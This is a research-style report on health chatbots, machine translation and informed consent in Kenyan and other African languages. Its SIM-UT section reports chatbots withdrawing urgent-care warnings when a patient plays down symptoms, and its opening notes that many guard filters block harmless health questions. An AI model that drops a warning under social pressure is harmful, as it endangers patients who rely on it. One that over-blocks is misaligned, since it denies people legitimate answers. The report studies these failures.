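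Many services use a filter called a guard model to screen what people ask a chatbot. In the *AfriGuard* tests, nearly half of the existing guard models scored 53% or less at sorting African-language requests into harmful and harmless, where random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the others tended to block harmless ones. A clinic that added one of the stricter filters might mainly stop patients from getting answers.

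Training on local examples helped a lot. Azime and colleagues built a guard model with only 270 million parameters, small enough to run on a modest computer, that competed with models up to 30 times its size. They also trained small chatbots on the same kind of material, and the chatbots began refusing or redirecting harmful requests instead of giving broken answers. A developer could do this for Dholuo or Kikuyu, but native speakers would first have to check the examples, including many ordinary questions about wombs, pregnancy and sex that the filter should let through.

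## Health chatbots that answer patients in African languages

Mothers in Kenya send about 15,000 questions a day to an AI service called PROMPTS. It began as automated appointment reminders from Jacaranda Health, a Nairobi non-profit. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), women started replying to the reminders to ask whether avocados were safe or swelling was normal. PROMPTS now serves patients of public clinics in 24 of Kenya's 47 counties. It uses free text messages, so it works on a basic phone without internet access.

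### What happens to a mother's text

The system triages health messages from pregnant women, such as one reporting a headache. Two technical documents from 2023 describe how it was built: *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, and Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings*.

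1. The system cuts her text into fragments of words, which helps it cope with misspellings and abbreviations.
2. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, estimates how likely the text is to be about each of 58 broad subjects. For some subjects, a second classifier narrows the choice, for example from pain in general to back pain. The full list has 176 kinds of question.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a risk score that experts have set for that subject, and adds up the results. The total decides how soon the helpdesk sees her message.
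4. If the classifier is at least 75% sure of the subject, the system sends a clinically vetted reply about headaches. Pregnant women get one version, and women who have given birth get another.
5. The system asks whether this answered her question. A "Yes" closes the case. After a "No", any other reply or silence, the helpdesk follows up.

The weighted total in the third step can be low even when a message may be urgent. Suppose bleeding has a risk score of 100 and diet a score of 0. If the classifier gives a text a 70% chance of being about diet and a 30% chance of being about bleeding, the total is only 30, though any nurse would want to see that message.

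PROMPTS now flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent, NPR reports. These messages go into a special queue instead of getting an AI reply, and a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Each of the 18 nurses would have about 58 urgent messages a day even if none took a day off, so the calls can't be long.

Fixed replies have the advantage that a person can check all of them before any woman receives one. With 176 kinds of question and two versions of each answer, there are at most 352 texts, which a Dholuo speaker with medical training could check in a few weeks.

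Jacaranda has since moved towards using a language model to write an answer for each woman. The news site Context reported Jacaranda's plan to replace pre-written replies with tailored ones from UlizaLlama, a Swahili health model, with a starting target of about 85% accuracy. *Demo* (2025) describes UlizaMama, a model based on Llama 3 that was answering over 12,000 questions a day, and an automated auditor that assesses its answers. In its MIT Solve entry, *PROMPTS*, Jacaranda says that by 2026 the service ran on a version of Google's Gemma adapted for African languages, and that it answers common questions automatically and passes riskier ones to nurses. Tailored answers can address a woman's own circumstances, but nobody can check them all before they are sent.

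### Which languages it understands

NPR lists the languages as English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mix of the two. Many women switch between languages within a single text message, and the first version of the system handled this badly. From 2018 it ran every message through Google Translate and classified the English result. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2014 test by Patil and Davies in which Google Translate did worst in Swahili, at about 10% accuracy.

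The version that went live in June 2022 processes the original text. Its developers started with XLM-RoBERTa, which had been trained on English and Swahili separately, and trained it further on 939,819 of the mothers' messages by hiding 15% of the words and having the model predict them. This reduced the model's uncertainty about a hidden word from the equivalent of choosing among about 109 equally likely candidates to choosing among about 3.6, though the test apparently used the same collection of messages as the training.

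Among messages that helpdesk staff had labelled, the share assigned to the right subject rose from 60% to 78%. The new system also used a different classifier and different training data, so the gain does not measure how much the translation step had reduced accuracy.

Dholuo and Kikuyu are not among the languages NPR lists. Jacaranda Health says incoming texts include "other local Kenyan languages" but does not name them or give separate accuracy figures for them. If a woman wrote in Dholuo, the 75% rule should send her message to a person if the classifier's confidence is low, but it may not be. Jacaranda Health found that unclear texts from pregnant women mostly landed in a catch-all category for general pregnancy questions, so a Dholuo text about bleeding could get a general answer.

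Another Kenyan service, Mobile WACh, let women choose automated messages in English, Swahili or Dholuo, and nurses answered their replies. *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya* (Ngao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that 5.4% of 65,572 messages from women were in Dholuo and about half were in English. People often text in the language they learned to write at school, so this doesn't mean that few women would prefer Dholuo.

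Ngao and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify urgent messages. Their best model found only 45% of them, and half of the messages it flagged were not urgent. The task was hard partly because about 30% of the women's messages had fewer than ten characters. One urgent message was just "yeah", in reply to a nurse who had asked whether the woman still had a headache. Current models should do far better, since this one's only training in Dholuo came from a few hundred of the women's messages, but they would still need the nurse's question as input.

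Jacaranda is expanding to other languages outside Kenya. eHealth Africa (2026) announced a launch in Kano, Nigeria, which will offer Hausa and English and is planned to reach 25,000 mothers. Small models lost most of their medical accuracy when questions were in Hausa instead of English, so the choice of model will matter a great deal in Kano.

### How many emergencies does it miss?

Neither technical document gives a rate of missed emergencies. Jacaranda Health reports an average recall of 84% for the first classifier, meaning that it recognised about 84 of every 100 questions of a given kind. Some of the other 16 would still reach a nurse, because the system might label them as a different urgent subject. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 78% for bleeding, so about a fifth of the texts labelled as bleeding were about something else. Precision does not measure how many texts about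 bleeding got a different label.

In Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, Jacaranda's technology director gives later, higher figures of 90–93% accuracy in identifying a message's type and urgency. At this scale, even a good system would miss many women. PROMPTS flags 1,050 messages as urgent each day. If it caught nine in ten urgent messages and raised no false alarms, it would miss about 117 more each day.

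The question at the end of each automated reply catches some of these errors, but it relies on the woman to notice that something is wrong. If she has a dangerous headache and receives a reassuring reply about ordinary headaches, she may well answer "Yes".

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence on whether PROMPTS changes what women do. The researchers randomly selected half of 40 health facilities and invited pregnant women there to join the service. Among the 6,139 women in the trial, those at the PROMPTS facilities scored 0.08 standard deviations higher on knowledge, enough to move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They also prepared slightly better for birth and newborn care.

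The trial found no significant effect on seeking care for danger signs. Jacaranda Health, citing its own tests, had claimed that PROMPTS users were 3.51 times as likely to seek such care. The randomised trial deserves more weight, although it finished in August 2022, so most of the women used the older system, which translated everything into English. Ten of the 40 facilities were in Siaya, where most people speak Dholuo, or in Nyeri and Kirinyaga, where most speak Kikuyu. As elsewhere, the messages there were in English or Swahili.

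### When a patient argues with the warning

A chatbot can also recognise an emergency and then reverse its assessment. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots from India, South Africa and Kenya. The Kenyan chatbot coaches women with diabetes, including during pregnancy. In chats of up to ten turns, another AI model played the patients, using personas that local staff had checked against real conversations.

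The chatbots first told the patient to get urgent care, but withdrew that advice when she played down the symptoms without adding any medical information. One agreed that reduced movement by the baby at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the patient suggested that babies sleep a lot. Another agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning. General models and the medical model MedGemma both did this.

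Simulated patients can show that a failure is possible, but not how often real women would encounter it. The failure matters for consent because a patient who turns down urgent care needs to know what may follow. A woman who can't afford a hospital bill has good reason to say she feels fine. If the chatbot then withdraws its warning, her decision to stay at home may wrongly look like an informed refusal.

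### Rwandan health workers' questions

The strongest results in an African language come from Rwanda, where the users were community health workers, not patients. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 of these workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases. Nurses rejected 1,534 recordings as unclear or incomplete, leaving 5,609.

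Software transcribed the questions and translated them into English, and linguists corrected the transcripts and translations. They changed nearly 80% of the translations by a local system but only 4% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's result is impressive, but it applies only to translating into English, which is easier than translating from English.

Five models then answered the questions. Four received each question in both English and Kinyarwanda, and answered in the language of the question with no translation step. The fifth, Meditron, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. For comparison, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses also wrote answers.

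Six senior Rwandan doctors rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. They discussed any scores more than a point apart and dropped the questions they couldn't agree on. That left 401 questions in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

All the models scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini 2 averaged 4.49, which was 0.83 points above the general practitioners, and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. In Kinyarwanda, the scores of the four usable models fell by only 0.15 points on average and were still higher than the clinicians' scores. An answer from a model cost less than half a US cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a doctor's.

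Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' brevity explains part of the gap. One worker asked how to help a woman who had become distressed while commemorating the 1994 genocide. The clinician replied with one paragraph that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder and recommended a psychiatrist. Gemini's reply filled most of a page with breathing exercises, advice on listening and places to refer her. Raters who look for omissions will prefer the longer answer, but sending it to a basic phone would take dozens of text messages.

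The questions were also easier to answer than a patient's would be. The workers were trained to describe a case by giving the patient's age, history and symptoms, and they could judge whether a reply made sense. A frightened woman who texts "yeah" gives none of these details, and she has nobody to correct a bad answer. The clinicians scored lowest on family planning, with 3.42 for doctors and 3.24 for nurses. The sterilisation cases concern family planning too, so a good chatbot might improve on what some women are told now.

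### Translating in and translating out

Suppose a chatbot works through English, and each of its three steps (translating the question, answering it and translating the answer) keeps the key point 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of answers that keep it is:

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

In practice, errors at different steps are correlated. A question about an unusual operation is hard to translate in both directions and hard to answer, while one about avocados is easy at every step. The table shows the effect of this correlation when each step succeeds 90% of the time on average.

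| Where the failures fall | Answers that keep the key point |
|---|---|
| never on the same question | 70% |
| independently | 73% |
| mostly on a hard fifth of the questions | 79% |
| always on the same questions | 90% |

The third row assumes a 98% success rate per step for easy questions and 58% for hard ones. The overall success rate is above 73%, but only about 20% of hard questions get through all three steps (0.58³ ≈ 0.195). A developer could therefore report an accurate average even though a woman asking about sterilisation would probably get a wrong or incomplete answer.

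One step can also affect how likely the next is to go wrong. A model may compensate for a bad translation, for example by guessing that "my baby has a frog" means the baby has a fever. In other cases, a clumsy English translation makes a wrong answer more likely.

The worst case is two translation errors that hide each other. Google Translate turned "gonorrhoea" into the Tigrinya word for "diabetes". If a system swapped the two words in both directions, a woman could ask about gonorrhoea and receive advice about diabetes that used the word "gonorrhoea". Neither she nor a clinician reading the English record would notice anything wrong.

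Answering directly avoids both translations, and the small loss in Kinyarwanda suggests this can work well when the model is proficient in the language. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Dholuo or Kikuyu, so for now a developer would have to test both designs on the same questions.

### AI-written health campaigns in Kenya and Nigeria

Health organisations also use AI to write messages that patients haven't asked for. In *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging*, Addie and McNealy (2025) compare 80 conventional messages about vaccine hesitancy and maternal health, from health ministries and local organisations, with 40 on the same subjects from ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H., a World Health Organization chatbot.

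Neither the AI messages nor the conventional ones were better overall. The AI messages contained more cultural references, but these were often shallow and sometimes wrong, and the messages had frequent language errors. S.A.R.A.H. was medically precise but formulaic, and often gave incomplete responses. The conventional messages were more accurate but made little use of community knowledge. Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*, another account of the study, quotes an AI-written post for young Kenyans with the slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" The post was meant to calm fears that vaccination affects fertility.

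The researchers assessed the messages but did not measure what readers understood or did, and 40 messages from two systems is a small sample. The finding most relevant to consent is that nearly all the messages, whether written by people or AI, treated the audience as passive recipients of expert knowledge. A hospital shouldn't reuse campaign text in a consent explanation, which has to leave the patient free to say no, whereas a campaign may reasonably try to persuade.

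### Where information turns into consent

The same chatbot can do quite different jobs for the same woman. The examples below are invented.

| What happens | The chatbot's role | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| She asks whether she can eat avocados | general information | nothing |
| She reports swollen legs | helping her decide whether to travel to a clinic | an examination |
| She asks what a tubal ligation is | preparing her for a consent conversation | her own risks and options |
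| She asks whether to accept the operation her doctor has proposed | taking part in the consent decision | her records and the doctor's reasons |
| The hospital tells her to ask the chatbot, then gives her a form to sign | replacing the consent conversation | an explanation from her provider |

In the last case, the hospital would have trouble under the Marura judgment, because if an earlier clinic's explanation cannot replace the hospital's own, a chatbot's probably cannot either.

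Health chatbots that speak African languages could do a lot of good. Smisha Agarwal, a digital health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that language models let a conversation centre on what the mother wants to know instead of what the health system decides to tell her. A woman who has asked her questions in private, in her own language, may be more willing to question a surgeon.

But a patient can ask only about what she already suspects. LAW would have had no reason to ask a chatbot whether her sterilisation was permanent. Kenya's Health Act requires the provider to raise such matters without being asked. A chatbot that only answers questions can leave a patient uninformed even if all its answers are correct.

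After a mother enrols in PROMPTS, Jacaranda Health texts her to ask permission to use her data, and it cites this request as its way of complying with Kenya's Data Protection Act. The current model was trained on millions of conversations with mothers. A woman who reads only Dholuo would need someone to translate the request before she could decide whether her own texts should be used this way.

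## What patients understand from a translated explanation

Patients may misunderstand a perfect translation or guess the right meaning from a bad one, and unlike raters looking for translation errors, they don't have the original text to compare it with. Researchers rarely measure translation errors and readers' understanding together. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, measured both with Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London.

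### A cancer booklet in Bengali

Myeloma is a blood cancer that drugs can control but not cure. The charity Myeloma UK explains the treatment in an "Easy Read" booklet, written to a European standard for simple text. Hibbs and colleagues had the booklet translated into Bengali separately by a professional translator and by Google Translate, which many British hospitals and charities use through a website tool.

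The researchers recruited 123 healthy adults who preferred to get medical information in Bengali or Sylheti and could read Bengali. They asked them to imagine helping a friend or relative who had just learned that they had myeloma. Each person received one of the two versions at random and answered questions about it. Readers counted as understanding the aim of treatment only if they identified its main goal and rejected the statement that the medicines can cure the disease completely.

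| | Google Translate | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor's mark out of 100 | 51 (fail) | 73 (pass) |
| Errors that changed the meaning | 11 | 1 |
| Other problems of accuracy | 19 | 4 |
| Readers who identified the main goal | 15 of 61 | 14 of 60 |
| Readers who knew the medicines do not cure | 24 of 61 | 29 of 60 |
| Readers who got both right | 10 of 61 (16.4%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |

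One of the machine's errors was in a list of what the medicine would help to do. It translated "kill as many myeloma cells as possible" as an order to the patient. Readers of the two versions still rated the clarity of the language similarly.

### Why the better translation made no measurable difference

The trial was too small to show that the two versions work equally well. By a rough calculation from the counts, the professional version could have raised understanding by as much as 12 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 14. With about 60 readers in each group, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the better version raised understanding from 15% to about 37%.

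Scores were also too low for a difference to show (a floor effect). Only 44% of all readers correctly answered the true-or-false question about a cure, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Some may have skipped the question, which Hibbs and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. Others probably assumed that medicine is meant to cure and still believed this after reading either version.

The main outcome covered a single fact, so it could miss a harmful error elsewhere in the booklet. A broader comprehension score also showed no difference, but it covered only what the researchers had thought to ask. They tested one booklet in one language with one translation system. Real patients would care more about the answer than volunteers do, but they would also be ill and frightened.

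The result is therefore a poor argument for using the machine translation, but much better evidence that a written translation may achieve little by itself, because 51 of the 60 people who read a competent translation of a deliberately simple booklet missed its most important point. Translation is only part of the problem, since *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed studies of what patients understand when they consent and found that their understanding was limited in general.

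### A consent form in two languages

One to two weeks later, 91 of the same people completed a mock consultation, in which a doctor explained the treatment through a professional interpreter speaking Bengali, which Sylheti speakers normally understand. Half, again chosen at random, had the usual English consent form. The others had a form with a professional Bengali translation line by line alongside the English.

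With the English form, 16 of 46 people (34.8%) understood that the treatment would not cure the disease. With the bilingual form, 27 of 45 did (60.0%), or about one more person for every four who received it. After adjusting for age, education, English and other differences, Hibbs and colleagues estimated that the bilingual form multiplied the odds of understanding by 3.73. The 95% confidence interval was 1.38 to 10.14, so the true benefit could be modest or very large. People attended in small groups, so a good question from one person could have helped several of them understand.

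Hibbs and colleagues suggest two explanations: people could read the Bengali while they listened, and the interpreter could read the specialist terms aloud instead of inventing a translation on the spot. A Kenyan nurse who grew up speaking Dholuo but trained in English has the same difficulty, and a bilingual form would give her the Dholuo for "permanent".

The bilingual form also made people more confident that they had understood, although 18 of the 45 who had it were still wrong about the cure. The comparison was between a professional translation and no translation, so it provides no support for machine-translated bilingual forms. An interpreter might notice mistakes in such a form, or might read them out to the patient.

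### How fieldworkers translate "research" and "randomisation"

Most Kenyan fieldwork on consent concerns medical research, which involves ideas that ordinary treatment does not need, the most basic being research itself. A Dholuo information sheet for CHV-NEO (2022), a text-messaging study for mothers and newborn babies, uses the word *nonro* for the study, which is related to a verb for examining or investigating. The sheet also contains the phrase *nyalo konyo reso ngima nyathi*, roughly "can help save a child's life", so a mother could easily mistake the study for a health service.

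Other African languages have the same overlap. *Trial Forge Guidance 3* describes work in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, where the Swahili words for research, *utafiti* and *uchunguzi*, can also refer to tests a doctor orders. *Post-consent assessment of dental subjects' understanding of informed consent* reports that the closest Yoruba and Hausa words for research also mean "investigation". A person who agrees to an "investigation" at a clinic may expect a diagnosis.

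The research programme in Kilifi set up a committee to deal with such words. *Strengthening the Informed Consent Process in International Health Research through Community Engagement* (Boga, Davies and colleagues, 2011) describes how nurses, scientists, community workers and a translator wrote each idea directly in the local languages instead of translating an English form.

| Idea | Difficulty | Wording the committee chose |
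|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | words for "chance" also suggest luck | a system that gives everyone the same chance of being included, "without favouritism" |
| Confidentiality | *siri*, "secret", sounded sinister and was inaccurate | only a limited number of people closely concerned with the research will know |
| Standard treatment | people could not tell it from the treatment under test | the treatment the Ministry of Health recommends |
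| Amount of blood | millilitres meant little | teaspoons or bottle tops |

Even the careful wording for randomisation is slightly inaccurate. It describes randomisation as deciding who gets into a study, but in most trials it decides which treatment people get after they join.

*Lost in Translation* (Mack, Ramirez and colleagues, 2013) reports that two Swahili definitions of randomisation failed when tried on groups of women in Mwanza, Tanzania. After hearing the first, women thought that they would "take a side" or "be selected", as if somebody would be choosing. At first, women also took "effectiveness" to mean that someone had swallowed the medicine. They understood it after the researchers told them about a malaria drug that cured only some of the people who took it.

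A placebo, a dummy treatment used for comparison, is at least as hard to explain. *Improving understanding of clinical trial procedures among low literacy populations* (Ndebele, Wassenaar and colleagues, 2012) reports that 61% of the people tested in Malawi scored low on placebos, randomisation and blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). The researchers then wrote a story that explained all three through farming.

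A correct word can also frighten people. In northern Ghana, fieldworkers had to use the local word for "bottle" to translate the "tube" for a blood sample, according to *Informed consent in genomic research and biobanking*. A rater comparing the two texts would probably have found nothing to correct, but people pictured something the size of a beer bottle, and the study needed about five tubes from each person.

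No comparable list of tested wordings seems to exist for Dholuo or Kikuyu. A hospital can get a machine translation of "placebo" in either language, but it will have no record of what Luo or Kikuyu patients understand it to mean.

### What participants in Kenya remembered

*An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents* (Afolabi, Rennie and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey in Siaya, a rural county where most people speak Dholuo. The researchers questioned 107 adolescents, 92 parents and 36 young adults about a study of how learning an HIV test result affects young people. The participants had given consent two to four weeks earlier, and a computer read the questions aloud in Dholuo, Swahili or English.

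The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Among the young adults, 89% correctly picked the purpose of the study from a list. In at least one of the three groups, fewer than 20% could state the purpose in their own words. The same was true of all six other open questions, including one about what bad things could happen. But many participants disliked having to type their answers or dictate them to staff, so the low scores partly reflect the effort of answering.

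Most participants knew that taking part was voluntary, including all the young adults and 94% of the parents, although 49 of the 92 parents had signed a form that their child brought home, with no staff present to explain it. The researchers did not report separate results for people who used Dholuo.

*Taking social relationships seriously* (Gikonyo, Bejon and colleagues, 2008) reports interviews in Kilifi with 189 people, nearly all mothers, whose children had just joined a malaria vaccine trial. Some of the children would get a malaria vaccine and others a rabies vaccine, for comparison.

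| Question | Correct | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Will all the children be given a malaria vaccine? | 85% | 16% |
| Why must you stay at the clinic for an hour after the injection? | 80% | 14% |
| How many injections will a healthy child receive? | 49% | 31% |
| What is this research for? | 35% | 26% |
| Can a child who has had a vaccine still get malaria? | 29% | 44% |

The last question matters most for safety because a mother who believes the injection has made her child immune may not worry about a fever.

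In group discussions months later, mothers seemed to understand far more than their quiz answers had suggested. One described her daughter's fever and vomiting and said she could not tell whether the girl had received the rabies vaccine or the malaria vaccine, which the researchers were still testing. Without technical terms, she had explained the comparison between vaccines, the blinding and the uncertainty about whether the malaria vaccine worked. Parents had found the quiz intimidating, like an exam, and some may have answered "don't know" in the hope of learning more.

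### What fieldworkers explain beyond the form

Besides handing out a form, the Kilifi researchers spoke to the chief and elders, held public meetings, visited homes and talked to parents again at the dispensary. Ten fieldworkers lived in the villages during the trial, so parents could raise matters that no form would cover, such as whether a child given the rabies vaccine would start to bark. There was also a rumour that the researchers were devil worshippers who would cut up children's photographs and cause fits.

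Fieldworkers had to respond to all this, sometimes with little training, and Gikonyo and colleagues suspect that some of their answers fed the rumours. The parents' consent rested partly on those conversations, which a check of the written translation would not cover.

Signing also meant something different from what the form said. The form allowed parents to withdraw, but one mother said that by signing "you have put a noose around your neck". A fieldworker who collected signatures felt that the parent's promise on the form counted for more than the researcher's.

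Chantler's *Community Engagement & Ethical Practice in Vaccine Research* followed two vaccine trials in Siaya between 2007 and 2009. Paid volunteers called village reporters connected the researchers with families and struggled to balance their loyalties to both. A Luo mother may therefore hear about a trial from a neighbour who is paid to help it run smoothly, and an accurate script would not remove that pressure.

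People may also misread the purpose of the conversation. *Tailoring Consent to Context* reports that participants in earlier research in Wolaita, Ethiopia, described the consent explanation with phrases such as "they taught me". Most had taken it for health education and did not realise it was meant to help them decide. In *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives*, Vreeman, Kamaara and colleagues (2012) recorded two meetings with 108 people in Uasin Gishu, western Kenya, who asked many questions about the benefits of research and few about its risks. A patient with these expectations could read a correctly translated list of risks and not realise she has a decision to make.

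Repeated explanation seems to help patients understand. Participants in an HIV prevention trial understood randomisation, blinding and placebos well after health workers had explained them repeatedly, according to *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation*.

### Video and audio in the Gambia

The main languages of the Gambia have no widely accepted written form, so researchers there usually train field staff to explain an English form aloud. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) compared this method with a video among 311 adults joining a malaria treatment trial. In the video, members of the trial team acted out what would happen, with recorded speech in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof. Animations showed side effects that were hard to act, such as dark urine.

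The median comprehension score was 64% with the video and 40% with the usual explanation. People who saw the video also remembered more at every visit over the next four weeks, although the video lasted 19 minutes and the usual explanation took at least 30. Women scored six points lower than men after the usual explanation but one point lower after the video.

Some of the clearest differences emerged in group discussions, where most people who had heard the usual explanation thought it morally wrong to leave the trial early, while most who had seen the video said they were free to leave. One man described the side effect of dark urine as passing *wonjo*, a popular red hibiscus drink.

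Besides adding pictures, the video used one carefully prepared translation, whereas field staff had to translate the English themselves each time. The trial therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the pictures and how much from the translation. In an earlier pilot of the video, described in *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population*, people scored well on risks and voluntary participation but worst on randomisation. Some viewers missed being able to ask questions, and one found the repetition boring.

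Kenyan hospitals could record similar explanations in Dholuo and Kikuyu. A human voice would be safer than a synthetic one for now, because a speech recogniser got many words wrong in synthetic Acholi speech.

### Speaking one language and reading another

Many Kenyans speak Dholuo or Kikuyu at home but read mostly in English or Swahili, the main languages of school. Women in the Mobile WACh service sent only about one text in twenty in Dholuo, even though the service offered it. The spelling also makes reading harder. Dholuo has nine vowels but only five letters for them, and neither Dholuo nor Kikuyu normally marks tone in writing. Practised readers work out the word from its context, which is harder in a sentence about an unfamiliar operation.

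Even in Swahili, a consent form can be harder to read than in English. The Hastings Center's *Clinical Trials Abroad* (2010) describes a test in which Kenyan volunteers read ten consent forms in simplified English and in Swahili, filling in words researchers had removed. Seven of the ten forms were significantly harder in Swahili. Poor translation may be one reason. The test may be another, because a single Swahili verb often includes the subject, tense and object, which makes the exact missing word harder to guess. The volunteers could read both languages, so their results do not apply to people who never learned English.

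Dialect can also matter. Hibbs and colleagues wonder whether speaking Bengali instead of Sylheti in the consultations contributed to the misunderstandings that remained even with the bilingual form. A translation system trained largely on Dholuo or Kikuyu Bibles could cause similar misunderstandings for patients who speak a more everyday variety.

Choosing familiar words takes more than asking a few people. In one round of discussions in Mwanza, women agreed on "duck's mouth" as a name for the speculum, the instrument used to examine the cervix. When Mack and colleagues offered the name to 31 other women, only two chose it, and most preferred "cervix opener".

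A nurse should ask which language a patient wants to listen to and, separately, which she finds easiest to read. A Luo farmer might prefer to hear about her operation in Dholuo and take home a page in Swahili for her daughter to read to her. *Left to cope alone* describes a similar approach by researchers in Kilifi in a study of extreme heat. People who could read reviewed the information sheet, and the others heard it in their own language with a witness they trusted.

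### Asking patients to explain it back

In teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to repeat the explanation in her own words, corrects whatever is missing or wrong, and asks again. As with the open questions in Siaya, a patient can't succeed by guessing. Before a sterilisation, a nurse might ask, "If your sister wanted this operation, what would you tell her about having children afterwards?" In the Marura case, this question would probably have shown that LAW did not know her operation was permanent.

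The evidence that teach-back improves surgical consent is encouraging but thin. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods appeared to work better than others, particularly when they included feedback or teach-back. It also describes a 2017 study of emergency patients, in which teach-back was associated with better memory of discharge instructions regardless of age or education. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, favoured teach-back based on role-played discussions of gallbladder surgery, but role-play is weak evidence about frightened patients.

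Few clinicians routinely use teach-back. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* found that 88% of research staff reported confirming participants' understanding, but most did so by asking whether there were any questions, and only 35% used teach-back. In an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, staff had not confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them. Asking for questions is a poor substitute because some participants don't feel able to ask any, including 40% of those in another study that the paper cites.

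The reactions to the quiz in Kilifi suggest that nurses should take some care in how they word a check of understanding. A nurse can say she wants to check how well she explained, so that patients do not feel they are sitting an exam.

Teach-back is less reliable when the nurse and the patient have no common language. The nurse can catch a mistranslation only if she understands the patient's answer, and an app that translates the answer into English could make a second error that hides the first. For example, if the patient says "I can have it undone later" and the app produces "I can have it done later", the nurse would think the patient was talking about scheduling and would not realize that the patient believes the procedure is reversible.

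### How accuracy and understanding combine

For any fact that a patient has no other way of learning, the two requirements multiply:

> share who learn the fact = share whose explanation contains it × share of those who understand it

If a translation omits that sterilisation is permanent, patients cannot learn this from it, however well they understand the rest. Even a perfect translation leaves 85% of readers uninformed if only 15% take the fact in, as happened with the professional booklet in London.

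The formula also helps explain why the 11 errors in the machine-translated booklet had no visible effect. Suppose an unclear translation misleads a third of the people who would otherwise have understood. If 15% would have understood, comprehension falls by five percentage points, and researchers would need nearly 700 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 60% would have understood, as with the bilingual consent form, the same flaw lowers comprehension by 20 points, and about 100 readers in each group would be enough.

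Translation errors therefore do the most damage where the rest of the explanation is good. A clinic that adds recordings, unhurried conversation and teach-back makes patients more likely to understand the text, including anything in it that is wrong.

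## Checking a translation and answering for its errors

Somebody has to catch a mistranslation before it reaches the patient, but the doctor or nurse responsible for the explanation often cannot read Dholuo or Kikuyu.

### Back-translation

A nurse who doesn't know Dholuo can still check an app's output by back-translation, which many apps offer with one tap. But the app then translates twice, and she sees only the combined result.

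| English to Dholuo | Dholuo to English | What she sees | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | a match | uses a sound translation |
| correct | wrong | a mismatch | rejects a sound translation |
| wrong | faithful to the error | a mismatch | rejects a bad translation |
| wrong | repairs the error | a match | gives the patient the error |

With Dholuo and Kikuyu, there is a particular danger that back-translation will repair an error and so hide it, because systems translate from both languages better than into them. Ambiguous English words can also hide an error. Google Translate turned a patient's "stool" into the Amharic for a seat, which a literal back-translation would have turned back into "stool". "Sterilise", mistranslated as "disinfect", could also come back as "sterilise".

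Suppose a consent form has 50 sentences and the machine mistranslates 10 of them. Back-translation reveals 8 of the 10 errors but also makes 8 of the 40 correct sentences look wrong. A nurse relying on this check would distrust 16 sentences, half of them correct, and approve 34, 2 of which are wrong. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures she would still get some false alarms and miss some errors.

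People may also trust back-translation too much. In a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, it made users more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations (cited in Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*).

The nurse can avoid some of this by asking a bilingual person who has not seen the English original to do the back-translation. That person cannot repair the text from memory, and is more likely than software to point out a sentence that makes no sense. The nurse can also write down questions before she reads the back-translation, such as "Can the operation be reversed?" and "What happens if she says no?", and look for the answers in it. This directs her attention to the facts the patient needs instead of to differences in wording.

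### Quality estimation

Quality estimation scores a translation without needing a professional translation to compare it with, and it is quick enough to run on every leaflet a hospital owns. The score does not identify which word is wrong, and the hospital still has to decide what score is too low.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used a version of COMET that scores sentences from −1 to 1. They set the cut-off points using a bilingual physician's judgements of 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations.

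| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.101 or more | the meaning is consistent with the source |
| 0.072 to 0.101 | the translation keeps most of the meaning |
| below 0.072 | the translation misses significant parts |

The best and worst labels are 0.029 apart on a scale two units wide, so small errors in the score can change the advice a doctor receives.

### Can physicians catch harmful errors?

Mehandru and colleagues then tested whether physicians make better decisions with these labels or with back-translation. They chose 28 sentences, many for their difficulty, from six sets of discharge instructions at a San Francisco hospital and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

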